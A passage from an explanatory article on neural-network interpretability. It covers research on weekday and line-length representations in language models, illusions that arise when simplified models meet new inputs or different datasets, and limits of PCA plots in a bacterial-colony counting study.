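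They then moved the activity from one day to another. The most probable answer passed through the days in order when they followed the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days when they followed a straight line. This is good evidence that the shape of the curve matters for the output, at least close to the output layer, where they made the changes.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the experiment at layer 2 of the same model. As they moved steadily around the circle, the output changed in steps, hardly changing near each day and changing quickly in between. Wurgaft and colleagues had made their changes at layer 28 of 32, where little computation remained to produce such steps.

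The gaps between the days might still represent something, such as the time of day. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted the point towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern, but clock times moved the points by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved the points about as far as clock times did.

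Gupta and colleagues got a clearer answer by changing the model's hidden activity. They used texts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and measured the hour that the model predicted next. Moving the activity up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large shift in a direction outside the plane of the circle made it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model uses information about the time of day, but a plot of the circle leaves out the direction that affects the predicted hour.

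Ordinary text gave a misleading picture at first. In 16-token web-page excerpts that ended in a weekday, the dots for each day were so scattered that they seemed to fill the gaps between days. Gupta and colleagues replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracted the average of the seven versions from each one. The scatter shrank to about a third of its original size, leaving seven separate clusters. Most of the scatter had come from the preceding text, which shifted the dots for all seven days together.

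They conclude that the model has seven separate states rather than a continuous circle. The time-of-day experiment supports this better than the steps do, because the model's scores for the weekday names account for much of the step pattern. They also note that weekdays are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour may behave differently.

### Counting characters in a line

A model that continues a text with a maximum line length has to predict where the lines break. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this without seeing the page.

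Researchers averaged the activity in an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components explained 95% of the variance among these averages, and the points formed a twisting curve. A weighted sum of the activations also predicted the character count very well ($R^2=0.985$), but a good prediction of this kind doesn't show whether the model stores the count along a straight line or a curve.

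Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve by removing the dimensions that contain it. This made predictions much worse when a line break came next, but had little effect otherwise. They then took a text whose last line was 42 characters long and swapped in the average activity for other lengths. Changing only the curve's six dimensions changed whether the model predicted a line break.

They also worked out how the model uses the curve. Some of its attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text, rotate the curve for the current count to line up with the curve for the line width. The match is strongest when the count is slightly below the width, which signals that the line is nearly full. In later layers, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie along roughly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that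 don't.

Here the picture and the interventions support the same explanation. But the researchers knew which quantity to look for and could measure it exactly. They note that this approach takes researchers a lot of time and becomes difficult for concepts that are harder to put into numbers.

### Simplified views and unfamiliar inputs

A projection that seems to contain everything the network uses may do so only for the inputs in the dataset, and may leave out what the network needs for new ones. Suppose we know the counting network only from the fourteen inputs with one, two or three 1s. For these, $h_1$ is always on and $h_4$ is always off, so two principal components keep 100% of the variance. If we remove everything outside these components, the network still answers all fourteen correctly, but it now gives 1 for both 0000 and 1111, where the original network gives 0.

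In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in networks trained on balanced brackets and on completing computer code. They simplified the networks' hidden activity with methods such as dimensionality reduction and clustering, then compared the simplified versions with the originals. The match was consistently better on familiar kinds of input than on some new ones. The simplified version sometimes failed on new inputs that the original network handled, and sometimes did better than the original, which would have led a user who trusted it to overestimate the network.

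A later paper, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), suggests one way this can happen. The largest principal components tend to mainly reflect properties that are easy to compute. In one small network, two components were enough to identify an easy property perfectly, but accuracy on a harder one was at chance with fewer than four.

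These results leave room for simplified views, but a user should test a plot before relying on it to explain new decisions. The test is to run the network with only the plotted components, on inputs unlike those in the picture.

### Meanings that change with the dataset

Users often label a node or a direction by looking at the inputs with the highest values. In the counting network, $h_2$ is on when at least two bits are 1. If the last two bits are 0 in every input of a dataset, $h_2$ is on only for 1100 and seems to detect whether the first two bits are both 1. If the first two bits are always 0, it is on only for 0011 and seems to detect whether the last two are both 1. Both descriptions fit their datasets perfectly but are wrong in general, because any two bits can turn the node on.

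*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reported this effect in BERT, an early language model. Individual nodes seemed to encode a single, simple concept but actually encoded something much more complex. According to the summary in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), a node seemed to encode entirely unrelated concepts in different datasets.

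The BERT study proposed distinguishing directions that have a meaning within one dataset from those that keep it everywhere. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, notes that the study still found some directions that keep their meaning everywhere. A direction's apparent meaning is therefore worth testing on several datasets, as Marks and Tegmark did when they took a direction found with statements about cities and applied it to statements about Spanish words.

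### Counting bacterial colonies

*Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (Zheng, Helian and colleagues, April 2026) shows how people use such pictures in practice. It examines MicrobiaNet, a network that counts the bacterial colonies in a small image of a clump. The network has difficulty with three or more colonies, which its developers had attributed to a shortage of training images of larger clumps.

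Zheng and colleagues plotted the outputs of the network's last layer using PCA and t-SNE. Images with zero, one or two colonies formed distinct clusters, while those with three to six overlapped so much that they almost formed one cluster. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is that these classes look alike.

The plots reasonably support a claim about position, since the network places many of these images close together. A table of its errors already made this likely, because most were confusions between neighbouring numbers such as five and six.

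The plots are a poor guide to how much information the network has. Zheng and colleagues also trained a version on equal numbers of images from each class. On its own training images, its F1 scores were between 0.78 and 0.87 for the classes with three to six colonies. (The F1 score accounts for both missed and wrongly added images and is at most 1.) The network could tell most of these images apart, but a person looking at plots of the same images could not, because the four classes still almost formed a single cluster.

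The plots also can't show why the network makes mistakes. Zheng and colleagues tested whether the shortage of images explained them by comparing the balanced version with the original. The balanced version had an average score of 0.76 on images not used in training, compared with 0.82 for the original, and they take this as evidence that the imbalance matters little. But they had balanced the classes by discarding images, which cut the training set from 17,050 to 3,997, and this loss of data could have hidden a benefit from balancing. A fairer comparison would train both versions on 3,997 images, one with the original class proportions and the other with equal ones.

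To test the effect of visual similarity, researchers would have to change it. They could edit the images so that the colonies in each clump are further apart, retrain the network and see whether it makes fewer mistakes. To explain a single mistake, such as counting five colonies as six, they could replace parts of the network's hidden activity with the corresponding parts from a similar image that it counted correctly, and see which replacement corrects the count.
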